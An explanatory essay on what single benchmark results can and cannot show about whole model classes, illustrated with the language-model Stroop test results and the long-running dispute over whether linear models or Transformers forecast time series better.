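# From one model configuration to a model class: what a single benchmark result can and cannot show

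## What is the difference between a result about one model and a claim about its class?

A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score that researchers use to compare machine learning models. A benchmark study always measures certain trained models, with certain settings, running in a certain way. Readers often take away a broader statement, called a class claim, about a model class, which is everything covered by a general name such as "Transformers", "linear models" or "language models". Some class claims follow from a single result and others would not follow even from a thousand, depending largely on what they assert about the members of the class.

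A press release from June 2026, PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, is a typical example of the step from results about particular models to a claim about their class. In the test, the Stroop task from psychology, people see colour words in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and have to name the ink colour instead of reading the word. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave lists of such words to two language models. GPT-4o got 91% of mismatched colours right on a list of five words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stable through twenty words and then fell to 24% at forty. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* (2026) reports that humans stay near 95% even in tests that last up to an hour. It also mentions a smaller follow-up with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that found only slight improvements.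 The tests covered five models in total, but the heading of the release is about AI. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, had already concluded from their first tests that executive control, which includes the ability to hold back an automatic response, is missing from the attention architecture itself.

### From one set of weights to everything that learns

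At its narrowest, a finding is about one checkpoint, the set of weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts) that a single training run produces. A broader finding is about the training procedure, which produces a different checkpoint each time its random choices change. One number, the seed, fixes those choices.

Thousands of papers have analysed BERT, a Google language model, mostly through a few public checkpoints. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) point out that findings from such papers apply to the "artifact", and that it is often unclear whether they also hold for the "procedure", which comprises the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function. To study the procedure, they trained BERT 25 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. On most tasks the original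 BERT scored within the range of the 25 new checkpoints, but it beat all of them on QQP, a benchmark of paired questions, and did worse than they did on SQuAD, a question-answering test. The original's QQP score would therefore have been too high an estimate for the procedure. The seed may not fully explain these differences, since Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the original setup exactly. They treat a claim about a procedure as a claim about the average score, $\theta = \mathbb{E}[L(S)]$, where $L(S)$ is the score of the checkpoint that seed $S$ produces, so a single checkpoint provides only one sample from the distribution being averaged.

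*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers in language processing test generalisation, sorts studies by the same distinction. It adds that even a study of a training procedure has to test individual trained models. Its results can therefore look just like those of a study of one checkpoint, and readers can learn only from the text what the numbers are evidence about.

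A model's score depends on how it is run as well as on its weights. Whoever runs it chooses the prompt, whether to allow tools, and how long the model may reason. A configuration is the complete specification of a model as it ran in the test. It includes the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers), the training data and recipe, the code, and the way the model was run. The same trained model can therefore have several configurations. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its Thinking mode can write and run a program that does the Stroop task without a mistake. The article treats this as a way around the model's weakness on the task, which is fair if the question is how attention works inside the network. If the question is what GPT-5 can do, the code-writing version is a different configuration with a different result.

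An architecture family contains all the configurations that share a basic design. Transformers, the networks behind most of today's language models, share attention, a mechanism through which the network weighs each item of its input against others. Models in the family can differ in nearly everything else, including size, depth, hyperparameters, data, code and manner of use. A single experiment can produce some findings that hold across such differences and others that don't. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined nine seeds each of four small Transformers from the Pythia suite, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It looked for attention heads (components of the attention mechanism) that focus on the immediately preceding word or word fragment. In all four sizes, such heads tended to appear after about a thousand of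 the 143,000 training steps. Their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of one size, and at 0.95 between sizes. Their place in the network varied from seed to seed, and more so from size to size. A claim that these heads emerge early in training therefore generalizes well across these models, while a claim that they sit in a particular layer does not. Trott deliberately chose about the easiest case for generalization, with one suite of models and one training dataset, and a Transformer trained on other data could still break the pattern.

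The broadest class is learned models in general, where the architecture varies too. A claim about this class is mainly about the problem the models are meant to solve. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams used a survey that had followed families for years to try to predict how the children were doing at 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Some researchers asked whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable, which would limit every possible model. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the results do not show this, because the sample of 4,242 families was small for its 12,942 variables and the survey missed things that mattered, such as one girl's strong social network outside her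 immediate family.

### Five things a class claim can assert

Suppose each member $c$ of a class gets a score $s(c)$ on some benchmark, and the pass mark is $t$. A claim about the class can then mean at least five different things.

| The claim | In symbols | What one success proves | What one failure proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some member can do it | $s(c) \ge t$ for at least one $c$ | The claim is true | Nothing about the other members |
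| Every member does it | $s(c) \ge t$ for all $c$ | Only that this member does it | The claim is false |
| Members do it on average | mean of $s(c) \ge t$ | Little: one data point in favour | Little: one data point against |
| The best member reaches $t$ and no more | $\max s(c) = t$ | The best member scores at least this high; a score above $t$ refutes the limit | Nothing, since another member may do better |
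| Class A beats class B | Depends on which members meet | If one A beats one B: not every B is as good as every A | If one A loses to one B: not every A beats every B |

The claim that some models in a class can do a task requires the least evidence. If one trained model does well on a dataset, the lesson, as *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) describes it, is that a learning algorithm of that type can model that dataset. This holds even if the rest of the class does badly, provided that the success is real and not due to, say, test questions that leaked into the training data.

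One model's failure at a task is a single case, so it cannot show that every model in the class is incapable of the task. Often it does not even show that the model that failed is incapable of it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot set upper bounds on what an AI system can do. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation (the prompts, tools and other effort used to get a model's best performance) has gone far enough.

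One model's failure refutes the claim that every model in its class succeeds at a task, and one model's success refutes the claim that they all fail, if that is what "AI fails" means. *CogBattery* (2026) tested dozens of language models on a text version of the Stroop task. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they did not, while human accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On mismatched trials, the models answered with the word instead of the colour 37.6% of the time, and humans did so 4.2% of the time. The weakness appeared in every model family. But among the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, the excess over the human rate of such errors shrank to 8.9 percentage points, and only four models showed it.

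The evidence therefore supports claims about what language models tend to do, but counts against claims about what all of them do. Patel and colleagues used images of word lists, so the *text* results do not show that a large model would correctly handle forty words in coloured ink. But those results do make it harder to argue that the weakness is inherent in the architecture, if the large models are also Transformers, as is likely.

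A single model that can answer a question may also not answer it correctly every time, because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with elementary questions in families of four close variants. When retries counted, the five best models reached 100%. When a model had to succeed on every try and every variant, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues built the families around questions that at least one of five leading models had already answered incorrectly, so these figures do not describe easy questions in general.

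An average also needs a rule for how much each member counts. For a training procedure, drawing seeds at random supplies that rule. Nobody has one for an architecture family. Models exist because of particular research or commercial interests, as Trott observes, so they are not a representative sample of the possible ones. Ten variants of one company's model could count as ten members or as one. *CogBattery* addresses part of this problem by leaving out one model family at a time. The excess of word answers stays between 31.8 and 36.7 points whichever family is left out, so the result does not depend on any single family. This check is reassuring about existing models but provides no evidence about models that nobody has built.

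The claim that the best member of a class scores $t$ has two parts. It is easy to show that some member reaches $t$, because one model with that score is enough. It is harder to show that no member does better, because that claim covers every model the class might contain. Freiesleben and Zezulka would accept such a limit only if the models are diverse enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best of them to come close to the best possible predictor.

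Comparisons between classes are the hardest to interpret, because "A beats B" does not specify which members are being compared. Suppose three members of class A score 60, 70 and 90, and three members of class B score 75, 76 and 77. A has the best member, but B has the higher average (76 against about 73) and wins six of the nine possible pairings. A study that picks one model at random from each class will therefore favor B two times in three, though someone who wants the best available model would still do better to choose from A. Real comparisons also depend on the tuning budget, the number of hyperparameter settings researchers try before reporting the best. A class that got fifty tries may look better than a class that got two. Even when two models differ by a single new component and the newer one scores higher, *Targeting the Benchmark* calls this only an indication that the component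 may be responsible.

### Sentences without a quantifier

People have concluded that "Transformers forecast poorly", or something close to it, from tests in which a one-layer linear model outscored several Transformers at predicting time series. The sentence doesn't include "some", "all", "most" or "best", so readers have to infer which is meant. If it means that some Transformers forecast poorly, a single bad run proves it, but the claim is too weak to matter. A single good run would refute the claim that all of them do. The sentence may be about the typical Transformer, in which case we need to establish which ones are typical. It could also mean that even the best Transformer forecasts poorly, which takes far more evidence than a bad score, or that Transformers forecast worse than linear models, a comparison that depends on how much effort went into each. The sentence also doesn't specify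 how inaccurate a forecast must be to count as poor.

Everyday English is full of claims about a class that have no quantifier, such as "all" or "most", and they tolerate exceptions to very different degrees. "Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true even though most ticks do not. This makes such claims hard to test, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as an exception, a critic can treat it as a refutation, and neither is misusing the language.

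Published verdicts on planning by language models leave much for the reader to fill in. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark of planning problems, focused its trial run on two models, GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3, and concluded that large language models (LLMs) are, "as of right now", pretty ineffective at reasoning about actions and change. That phrase restricts the claim to models that existed at the time, but leaves open whether every such model is ineffective, or the average one, or even the best.

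*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) returned to the same benchmark with models that are also long out of date now. The best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the standard Blocksworld problems, which ask for a series of moves that restacks blocks into a given arrangement. A model that solves more than half of these problems can plan in one sense, so the title is correct only if planning means planning robustly and in general, which is roughly how the paper uses the word. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did surprisingly well on the same tests, though much less so as problems grew longer. The paper classifies those two as "large reasoning models" rather than LLMs, so their scores don't contradict its title. A reader who counts o1 as an LLM will draw a different conclusion from the same scores. A claim about a class depends on which models the class includes, and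 the name alone seldom settles that.

### Other models, other tasks

Whether a result extends to other models is a separate question from whether the benchmark measures the ability people take it to measure, which matters even for a single model. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the second question under construct validity, a term from psychological testing that concerns whether a score, together with some stated assumptions, supports the conclusion people draw from it. Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022), in *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, separate a learning problem, which is one dataset with one metric, from the task it stands for, such as reading comprehension. For example, question-answering models trained on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, do poorly on Reddit posts and newspaper articles, and testing more models on SQuAD would not have revealed this.

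The Stroop headline makes both generalisations, from five models to AI and from naming ink colours to attention. Either can be wrong even if the other is right. *CogBattery* also included a go/no-go task, another standard test of response control, in which the subject must respond to one signal and hold back at another. Overall, the models' false alarm rate did not differ reliably from the human rate of 21.4%, and the nine largest models made no false alarms. The text versions of these tasks leave out the timing and physical movement normally required, so this result is weak evidence that the models have better self-control. But it is evidence against reading the Stroop result as a general failure to hold back a response.

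How well a finding generalizes across tasks also depends on the kind of claim it makes. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in image classification, from new images, models did about 11 to 14% worse on it than on the original. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so claims that one model beats another still held, even though claims about how accurate a given model is did not.

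## Did a one-layer linear model show that Transformers cannot forecast?

It did not. In 2022 a one-layer linear model outscored several published Transformers on the standard forecasting benchmarks, but later that year a different Transformer outscored it. The argument has continued, largely because researchers on both sides have compared models that differ in more than their architecture.

The task is long-term time series forecasting. A dataset contains parallel series, such as the hourly electricity use of 321 customers or the readings of 862 traffic sensors on San Francisco freeways. A model receives the most recent $L$ values of each series, called the look-back window, and predicts the next $T$ values. The horizon $T$ is usually 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps. The usual score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

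### One matrix against four Transformers

An iterated forecaster predicts one value, adds it to its input and repeats until it has all $T$ values, so early errors affect later predictions. A direct forecaster outputs all $T$ values at once. Almost all the models in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), a survey of small forecasting models, are direct. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023), Zeng, Chen and colleagues noticed that earlier papers had compared direct Transformers only with iterated non-Transformer models. They suspected that much of the Transformers' advantage came from this difference. To test this, they built the simplest direct forecaster they could.

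For series $i$, with its last $L$ values in the column $X_i$, the model computes

$$\hat{X}_i = W X_i, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times L}.$$

The model is a single linear layer that predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. It applies the same weights $W$ to every series in the dataset and passes no information between series. With a window of 336 steps and a horizon of 96, $W$ contains 32,256 numbers. The DLinear variant splits the input into a smoothed trend and a remainder, applies a separate linear layer to each and adds the results. The NLinear variant subtracts the last value of the window before applying the linear layer and adds it back afterwards.

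Zeng and colleagues compared their linear models with FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer and Pyraformer on nine datasets. Five covered traffic, electricity use, weather, exchange rates and influenza-like illness. The other four, whose names begin with ETT, recorded the temperature of electricity transformers, the power-grid equipment. Zeng and colleagues reported that the linear models did better "in all cases", often with errors 20 to 50% lower. They ran some of the methods themselves and took the other scores from the paper that introduced FEDformer.

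"In all cases" refers to the best of the three linear models, chosen separately for each comparison. A single linear model has a slightly worse record. In another experiment in the same paper, the plain linear model does worse than FEDformer on the ETTh1 dataset at all four horizons. At the shortest, its error is 0.395, against 0.376 for FEDformer.

The Transformers also received less history than DLinear. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the default look-back window was 96 steps for the Transformers and 336 for DLinear. In hourly data, that is four days and two weeks. Traffic and electricity use follow a weekly cycle of 168 hours, so a model with the shorter window has no value from the same hour a week ago. In data recorded every ten minutes, 96 steps cover only 16 hours.

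### Longer windows and shuffled inputs

Zeng and colleagues addressed the concern that the linear model won because it had more history to work with. They varied the input window from 24 to 720 steps while forecasting 720 steps ahead, and found that the linear models improved considerably with more history while the Transformers stayed level or got worse. They concluded that a window of 96 steps suited most of the Transformers.

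The best check on this defence comes from Nie and colleagues, who wanted to show that Transformers do work. They reran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six different windows and kept the best result for each dataset and horizon. This hardly helped on the Traffic dataset. At the shortest horizon, FEDformer's error fell from 0.587 in the earlier paper to 0.576, while DLinear's was 0.410. Across the 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, FEDformer with its best window beat DLinear in three. Nie and colleagues say that these older Transformers easily overfit when the window is long, whereas DLinear tends to underfit when it is short. So the unequal windows were close to the best choice for each side, and the linear model's win over those particular Transformers holds up.

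That defence covers only the Transformers that somebody ran. For Transformers in general, Zeng and colleagues relied on an argument about attention, which on its own ignores the order of its inputs. If $P$ is a reordering of the time steps in the input $X$, then

$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X),$$

which means that shuffling the input merely shuffles the output in the same way. Word order matters less in language, they argued, because the words carry meaning of their own, whereas a single electricity reading means almost nothing apart from its place in the sequence.

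Transformers deal with this by adding a code $E$ for each position. In general, $\mathrm{Attn}(PX+E)$ is not equal to $P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X+E)$, so the network can distinguish one order from another. Zeng and colleagues accepted that position codes preserve some of the ordering but argued that losing temporal information was inevitable. That claim would extend their result to the whole class, but it is the weakest step in the paper, because the equation describes attention without position codes and does not limit what a network can do with them.

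Their experiments on order gave mixed results. They shuffled the time steps in the input window and measured how much worse the forecasts became. On exchange rates, the linear model's error rose by 27% on average, while the errors of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer changed by about a tenth of a percent. The Transformers' insensitivity to order is a failure here, because the most recent exchange rate is a very good forecast of the next ones. Repeating that rate beat all the Transformers by around 45%, and a model that does equally well on a shuffled window cannot be using that rate.

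On ETTh1, which has clearer cycles, shuffling raised the linear model's error by 81%, FEDformer's by 73% and Autoformer's by 57%, while Informer's changed by only 2%. Two of the three Transformers therefore depended heavily on order. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the time-series components built into FEDformer and Autoformer. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that insensitivity to order is a property of some Transformer designs and not of the whole class.

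They also removed Informer's components in stages until only a linear layer remained. For exchange-rate forecasts at the shortest horizon, replacing attention with a linear layer raised the error from 0.847 to 1.003. Removing other parts, such as the feed-forward layers, then cut it to 0.173, and removing the layer that encodes the inputs lowered it to 0.084. At the three longer horizons, replacing attention reduced the error, but removing everything else reduced it more. If attention were the main reason for Informer's poor forecasts, replacing it should have made the largest difference.

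To test whether the Transformers just needed more data, Zeng and colleagues trained FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of the Traffic data instead of the full training set of about 12,300 hours. The error was lower with the smaller set in seven of eight comparisons, and they concluded that the amount of training data had not limited these models. But the experiment reduced the data by only about 30%, so it is weak evidence about what a Transformer could do with a hundred times as much.

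Their stated conclusion is more careful than the argument from attention. They wrote that Transformers' abilities in long-term time series forecasting (LTSF) are exaggerated, "at least for the existing LTSF benchmarks". This restriction matters because of what the benchmarks contain. Zeng and colleagues suggested that long-term forecasting is only feasible for series with a fairly clear trend and cycle, which a linear model can already extract. In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that researchers across the field evaluate forecasting models mostly on data with strong, persistent cycles, which hides whether there has been real progress. A linear model's win on such data is weak evidence about how it would compare with Transformers on data with nonlinear patterns.

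### A Transformer with the same window

PatchTST, the model that Nie and colleagues proposed in reply, uses a standard Transformer encoder and changes what goes into it. It cuts each series into overlapping patches of 16 steps, one beginning every 8 steps, and treats each patch as a single unit of input. The number of units is

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{L-16}{8} \right\rfloor + 2,$$

so a window of 336 steps becomes 42 units. The model also processes every series separately with the same weights, a choice that Nie and colleagues call channel independence. Information about order enters in three places. The layer that encodes a patch gives each of its 16 values a separate weight, each patch gets a position code, and the final linear layer takes in the outputs for all 42 patches in sequence. The attention in the middle is still the ordinary kind, with the property that was supposed to make the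 loss of temporal information inevitable.

With the same 336-step window as DLinear, PatchTST had the lower mean squared error in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, with one tie and one loss. Some margins were large (0.367 against 0.410 on Traffic at the shortest horizon) and others were tiny (0.202 against 0.203 on electricity use at the longest). On most of the datasets, PatchTST also improved as its window grew, which the older Transformers had mostly failed to do.

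PatchTST's results should be discounted slightly for two reasons. Nie and colleagues copied DLinear's scores from the earlier paper without trying to improve them, although they did rerun the three older Transformers. They also left out exchange rates, the dataset on which Transformers had looked worst, arguing that in an efficient market the last price is already the best forecast. That argument is reasonable, but the omission removed a dataset on which PatchTST would probably have lost. PatchTST is still a counterexample to the claim that no Transformer can keep up with a linear model.

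Removing patches raised PatchTST's error on Traffic from 0.367 to 0.397. Removing channel independence instead raised it to 0.595, slightly worse than FEDformer's. The linear models already had channel independence, meaning that they handled each series separately with shared weights, whereas the older Transformers combined all the series at each time step into one input. Some of the apparent advantage of linear layers over attention may therefore have come from a design choice that is open to both.

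On the weather data, however, a Transformer with neither patches nor channel independence scored 0.177 at the shortest horizon, almost level with DLinear's 0.176 and well ahead of FEDformer's 0.238. So a fairly ordinary Transformer with a longer window could match the linear model on at least one of the original datasets.

### The linear model with a short window

A later defence of Transformers made the opposite mistake with the window. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, published a comparison with a title to the effect that Transformers are effective for time series forecasting; the Chinese edition is *Transformer 模型能够有效地进行时间序列预测 (使用 Autoformer)*. It compared Autoformer, one of the four models that had lost, with DLinear on three of the original datasets, scoring errors relative to those of a naive seasonal forecast. Autoformer had the lower error on all three,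 with 0.910 against 0.965 on Traffic, 0.751 against 0.831 on electricity use and 1.087 against 1.690 on exchange rates.

The models had to predict 24 hours of traffic from the previous 48, a much shorter forecast than in the original dispute. The Transformers also received calendar information, such as the day of the week, and DLinear did not, although Hugging Face describes the settings as the same for both models. DLinear had only the 48 hours of readings, which often don't show whether the next 24 hours fall on a weekday or a weekend. Hugging Face concedes that a linear model could pick up the weekend pattern from a long enough window. Its code also gives the Transformer some values from before the 48-hour window, but gives DLinear none.

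The comparison of several Transformers on Traffic is more useful. An original-style Transformer scored 0.876 when it treated each series separately and 1.046 when it took in all of them together. Informer scored 0.924 and 1.131 in the same two settings. DLinear's 0.965 lies between the two scores in both cases, so whether "the Transformer" beats the linear model here depends on how it handles the series, which is not clear from the name.

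Short windows became the norm in research papers too. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that most methods are compared at a window of 96 steps, and that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to this choice. One influential study used 96 for every model to make the comparison fair. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) points out that this put DLinear at a known disadvantage, since its creators had warned that it underfits with windows shorter than 336. In the paper's experiments on the weather data, tuning DLinear's hyperparameters, including the window, reduced its error at the shortest horizon from 0.198 with the common settings to 0.168. This 15% reduction is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field present as advances.

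*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect on Traffic. DLinear scored 0.609 with a window of 96 and 0.407 with a window of 336 and tuned hyperparameters, with calendar information in both cases. The solar power data provide a rough control because the window stayed the same length. DLinear scored 0.246 on them both times, which suggests that the longer window accounts for most of the difference on Traffic.

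Scores from several papers, all for Traffic at the shortest horizon, show how much the original verdict depended on the window.

| Model | Error, window of 96 | Error, window of 336 | Papers with these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 0.587 | 0.597 | Zeng and colleagues; Nie and colleagues |
| DLinear, no calendar information | 0.648 | 0.410 | Moretti and colleagues; Nie and colleagues |
| PatchTST | 0.477 | 0.367 | Nie and colleagues |

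If every model had received a 96-step window, DLinear would probably have lost to FEDformer on this dataset. With 336 steps each, DLinear wins easily. If only DLinear gets the longer window, it beats even PatchTST. A researcher could report any of these results without making an error in the experiment.

The table combines scores from different papers, which Moretti and colleagues advise against unless the setups are identical, so small differences in it are not meaningful. Their own run of PatchTST, again with a window of 96 and no calendar information, scored 0.383, compared with 0.477 for Nie and colleagues. Both runs have the same model name, dataset, window and horizon, yet their scores differ by about twice PatchTST's lead over DLinear at 336 steps.

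### No overall winner

Brigato and colleagues gave five leading models the same tuning budget of 40 trials per search, covering the window (from 96 to 512 steps), model size, learning rate and number of layers. They then trained the best version of each with three seeds. The models were DLinear, three Transformers (PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer) and TimeMixer, which uses simpler layers without attention. In total, they trained more than 3,500 networks across 14 datasets. The final version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extends the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks on 14 datasets, and still finds that small changes to the setup greatly alter how much progress there appears to be.

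In the 2025 version, no model was best throughout. The five models' average ranks by mean squared error ran from 2.93 to 3.21, whereas equally good models would each average 3 in the long run. DLinear was last by this measure, though it beat PatchTST on six of the 14 datasets. Brigato and colleagues added a sixth model of their own and ran a standard test for differences in rank, which gave a p-value of 0.95. This means that if all six models were equally good, rank differences at least this large would turn up about 95% of the time. The evidence therefore doesn't support naming a winner, but it doesn't prove that the models are equal either, because a test on only 14 datasets can easily miss a modest difference.

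iTransformer, which applies attention across series instead of across time steps, had the lowest average error at 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the next best model. Almost all of this lead came from one dataset, MotorImagery. Without it, iTransformer was still first at 0.48, but the next best model was at 0.49 and DLinear at 0.51.

The winner changed depending on which forecast horizon was left out. On six of the datasets, TimeXer came first when Brigato and colleagues left out the 96-step or the 192-step horizon, iTransformer when they left out 720 steps, and DLinear when they left out 336. The four averages imply that DLinear's error was higher at 336 steps than at 720, although forecasting normally gets harder further ahead, so DLinear may have won because leaving out 336 steps removed an unusual result.

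Researchers who propose new models also make such choices, and not necessarily in bad faith. The iTransformer paper averaged the four ETT datasets into one, on the grounds that they are similar. This is defensible, but according to Brigato and colleagues it raised the model's share of wins from 33% to 71%.

More modest claims about which class suits which data are also fragile. One large benchmark study recommended Transformers for series with clear patterns and linear models for series without them. Brigato and colleagues found that the study had left PatchTST out of that analysis. When they compared PatchTST with DLinear on one dataset of each kind, PatchTST did better on both. They acknowledge that two datasets are too few to establish the opposite rule, but the original advice rested on similarly thin evidence.

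### Changing one part at a time

Even a well-tuned comparison does not show why one model beats another. Moretti and colleagues argue that published forecasters differ in several ways that papers treat as implementation details, and they changed such details one at a time. The first was whether a model has parameters specific to each series in addition to those that all series share. These let the model learn, for example, that one customer's electricity use follows a different pattern from another's.

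Adding these parameters to an otherwise unchanged Transformer cut its error on electricity use from 0.151 to 0.136 but raised its error on Traffic from 0.392 to 0.417. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was below 0.001 for electricity use and at most 0.009 for Traffic, so neither change is likely to be due to chance. All four configurations are Transformers, and even a much more detailed description would fit all four if it did not mention these parameters.

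Series-specific parameters can reverse a ranking. As published, TimeMixer has them and iTransformer does not, and TimeMixer is slightly ahead on electricity use, with an error of 0.151 against 0.154. iTransformer is ahead when both models have them (0.139 against 0.151) and when neither does (0.154 against 0.180). The evidence suggests that TimeMixer's lead in the published comparison comes from a few extra parameters rather than its way of processing time.

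Calendar information had effects of similar size. On Traffic, adding it lowered the error from 0.479 to 0.417 for the Transformer, from 0.383 to 0.355 for PatchTST and from 0.648 to 0.609 for DLinear. Moretti and colleagues found that published benchmarks often compare models that receive this information with models that do not. They propose that authors list such choices on a standard form.

Replacing the attention in iTransformer with a simple feed-forward layer left the error almost unchanged on three datasets and lowered it from 0.208 to 0.194 on solar power. This complicates the case for Transformers, because a high score by one of them does not show that attention, the feature that defines the class, contributed much to it.

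The class of linear models is just as mixed. Moretti and colleagues compared ten models that process each series separately from the others. On the weather data, a linear model with separate weights for each series had the lowest mean squared error, 0.144, compared with 0.148 for PatchTST and 0.174 for a linear model with shared weights. They attribute this to the data's 21 series measuring different physical quantities, such as humidity and air temperature. On Traffic, where every series comes from the same kind of sensor, the linear model did better with shared weights, and PatchTST easily beat both versions.

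Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRecipe*, take this approach much further. They describe a forecaster as a set of interchangeable modules and test the combinations, which gives more than 100 architectures and over 10,000 experiments. Four of the models in the dispute look like this in their scheme:

| Model | Normalizes each window | Separates the trend | Combines information across | Unit of input | Core network |
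|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | No | No | Time steps | Time step | Transformer |
| Autoformer | No | Yes | Series | Time step | Transformer |
| DLinear | No | Yes | Time steps | Raw values | Simple layers |
| PatchTST | Yes | No | Time steps | Patch | Transformer |

DLinear differs from Autoformer in three of the five modules and from PatchTST in four. The core network is therefore only one of several possible reasons why DLinear beat Autoformer and PatchTST beat DLinear. PatchTST and Informer have the same type of core network but are at opposite ends of the results.

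Zhao and colleagues report that a full search of the module combinations finds forecasters that outperform the best existing ones, and that the best modules depend on the data and the task. Brachet et al. (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics*, also look for the cause of poor forecasts in the design of the early Transformers. They report better results after modifying models that had underperformed, which would be hard to explain if the whole class were at fault.

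### Which claims the evidence supports

Zeng and colleagues showed that some Transformers forecast worse than a linear model on the standard benchmarks, and the reruns with other windows confirm this for three of the four Transformers they tested. They name only six notable Transformers for long-term forecasting, so testing four gave good support to the broader claim that the forecasting Transformers published by 2022 do worse than a linear model. The result provides very little evidence about Transformers that nobody had designed yet.

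The claim that *every* Transformer loses to a linear model is false, because PatchTST, which is a Transformer, usually wins. The claim that every Transformer beats every linear model is also false, at least by mean squared error, because a linear model came first on the weather data.

None of these studies measures how well Transformers forecast on average. *TimeRecipe* comes closest because it tests a grid of designs, but a grid with more variants of patching would presumably make Transformers look better.

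PatchTST's scores show that the best Transformer is at least that good, and nobody has shown that a better one is impossible. For linear models, by contrast, ordinary least squares finds the weights that best fit the training data once the window, inputs and weight sharing are fixed, so a poor score is unlikely to result from poor training. But DLinear's improvement with a longer window shows that an estimate of the class's limit can still be far off if one of those choices is poor.

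As for which class is better, Brigato and colleagues' results support only the claim that a handful of well-tuned models, one of them linear, perform about equally over 14 datasets. A study of what attention itself contributes would have to use the same window, calendar information and weight sharing in the models it compares. It would also need to try more than one setting of each, because the series-specific parameters that help a Transformer forecast electricity use make its traffic forecasts worse.

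## Which other verdicts on a model class were overturned, and which held?

Later tests overturned a verdict against neural networks in forecasting competitions and a verdict in favour of game-playing agents that learn to predict their environment. They also found smaller speed-ups than had been claimed for new optimizers, the rules that adjust a language model's weights during training, although researchers disagree about how much smaller. The verdict that most changes to the Transformer architecture bring no benefit has held so far, but with an easily missed restriction.

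### Neural networks in the forecasting competitions

The dispute over linear models and Transformers had a precedent. Spyros Makridakis has organized public forecasting contests, called the M competitions, since the early 1980s. In *Statistical and Machine Learning Forecasting Methods* (2018), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos tested ten popular machine learning methods, including several kinds of neural network, on 1,045 monthly series from the third competition. Eight statistical methods did better overall, at every horizon and on both measures of error. Some of these were very simple, such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones.

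The fourth competition, M4, seemed to confirm this in the same year on 100,000 series. Six entries used only machine learning. None of them beat a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted forecast that repeats the last value.

Makridakis and colleagues limited their conclusion to the popular machine learning methods they had tested on one collection of series. They suggested ways to improve those methods and were optimistic about what machine learning could eventually do. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won M4 with a combination of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network, which the organizers classified as a hybrid. If they had counted every entry containing a neural network as machine learning, the winner would have been a machine learning method.

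In 2019 Boris Oreshkin and colleagues published N-BEATS, a pure neural network made of fully connected layers. Each block of layers contributes part of the forecast, subtracts the part of the input it has explained and passes the rest to the next block. On the M4 data its error was about 3% lower than Smyl's and 11% lower than a statistical benchmark's. N-BEATS was not a competition entry, and the correct answers were already public when it appeared, so its result deserves slightly less trust than Smyl's. It is still a good counterexample to the claim that pure neural networks cannot compete on such data.

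One likely reason for the reversal is that the later networks learned from more data. The 2018 study fitted every machine learning model to one series at a time, usually with little more than a hundred observations. N-BEATS learned a single set of weights from thousands of series, and Smyl's hybrid also shared weights across series. The poor results for neural networks in 2018 were therefore at least partly due to small training sets, not to a weakness of neural networks in general.

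In M5, held in 2020, the leading entries relied on LightGBM, a machine learning program that combines many decision trees, and easily beat the statistical benchmarks. But the test was also different, because M5 used Walmart's daily sales of thousands of related products, along with information about prices and holidays, which gave a flexible model much more to learn from. Fewer than one team in ten beat the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, so a typical entrant would still have done better to submit that benchmark.

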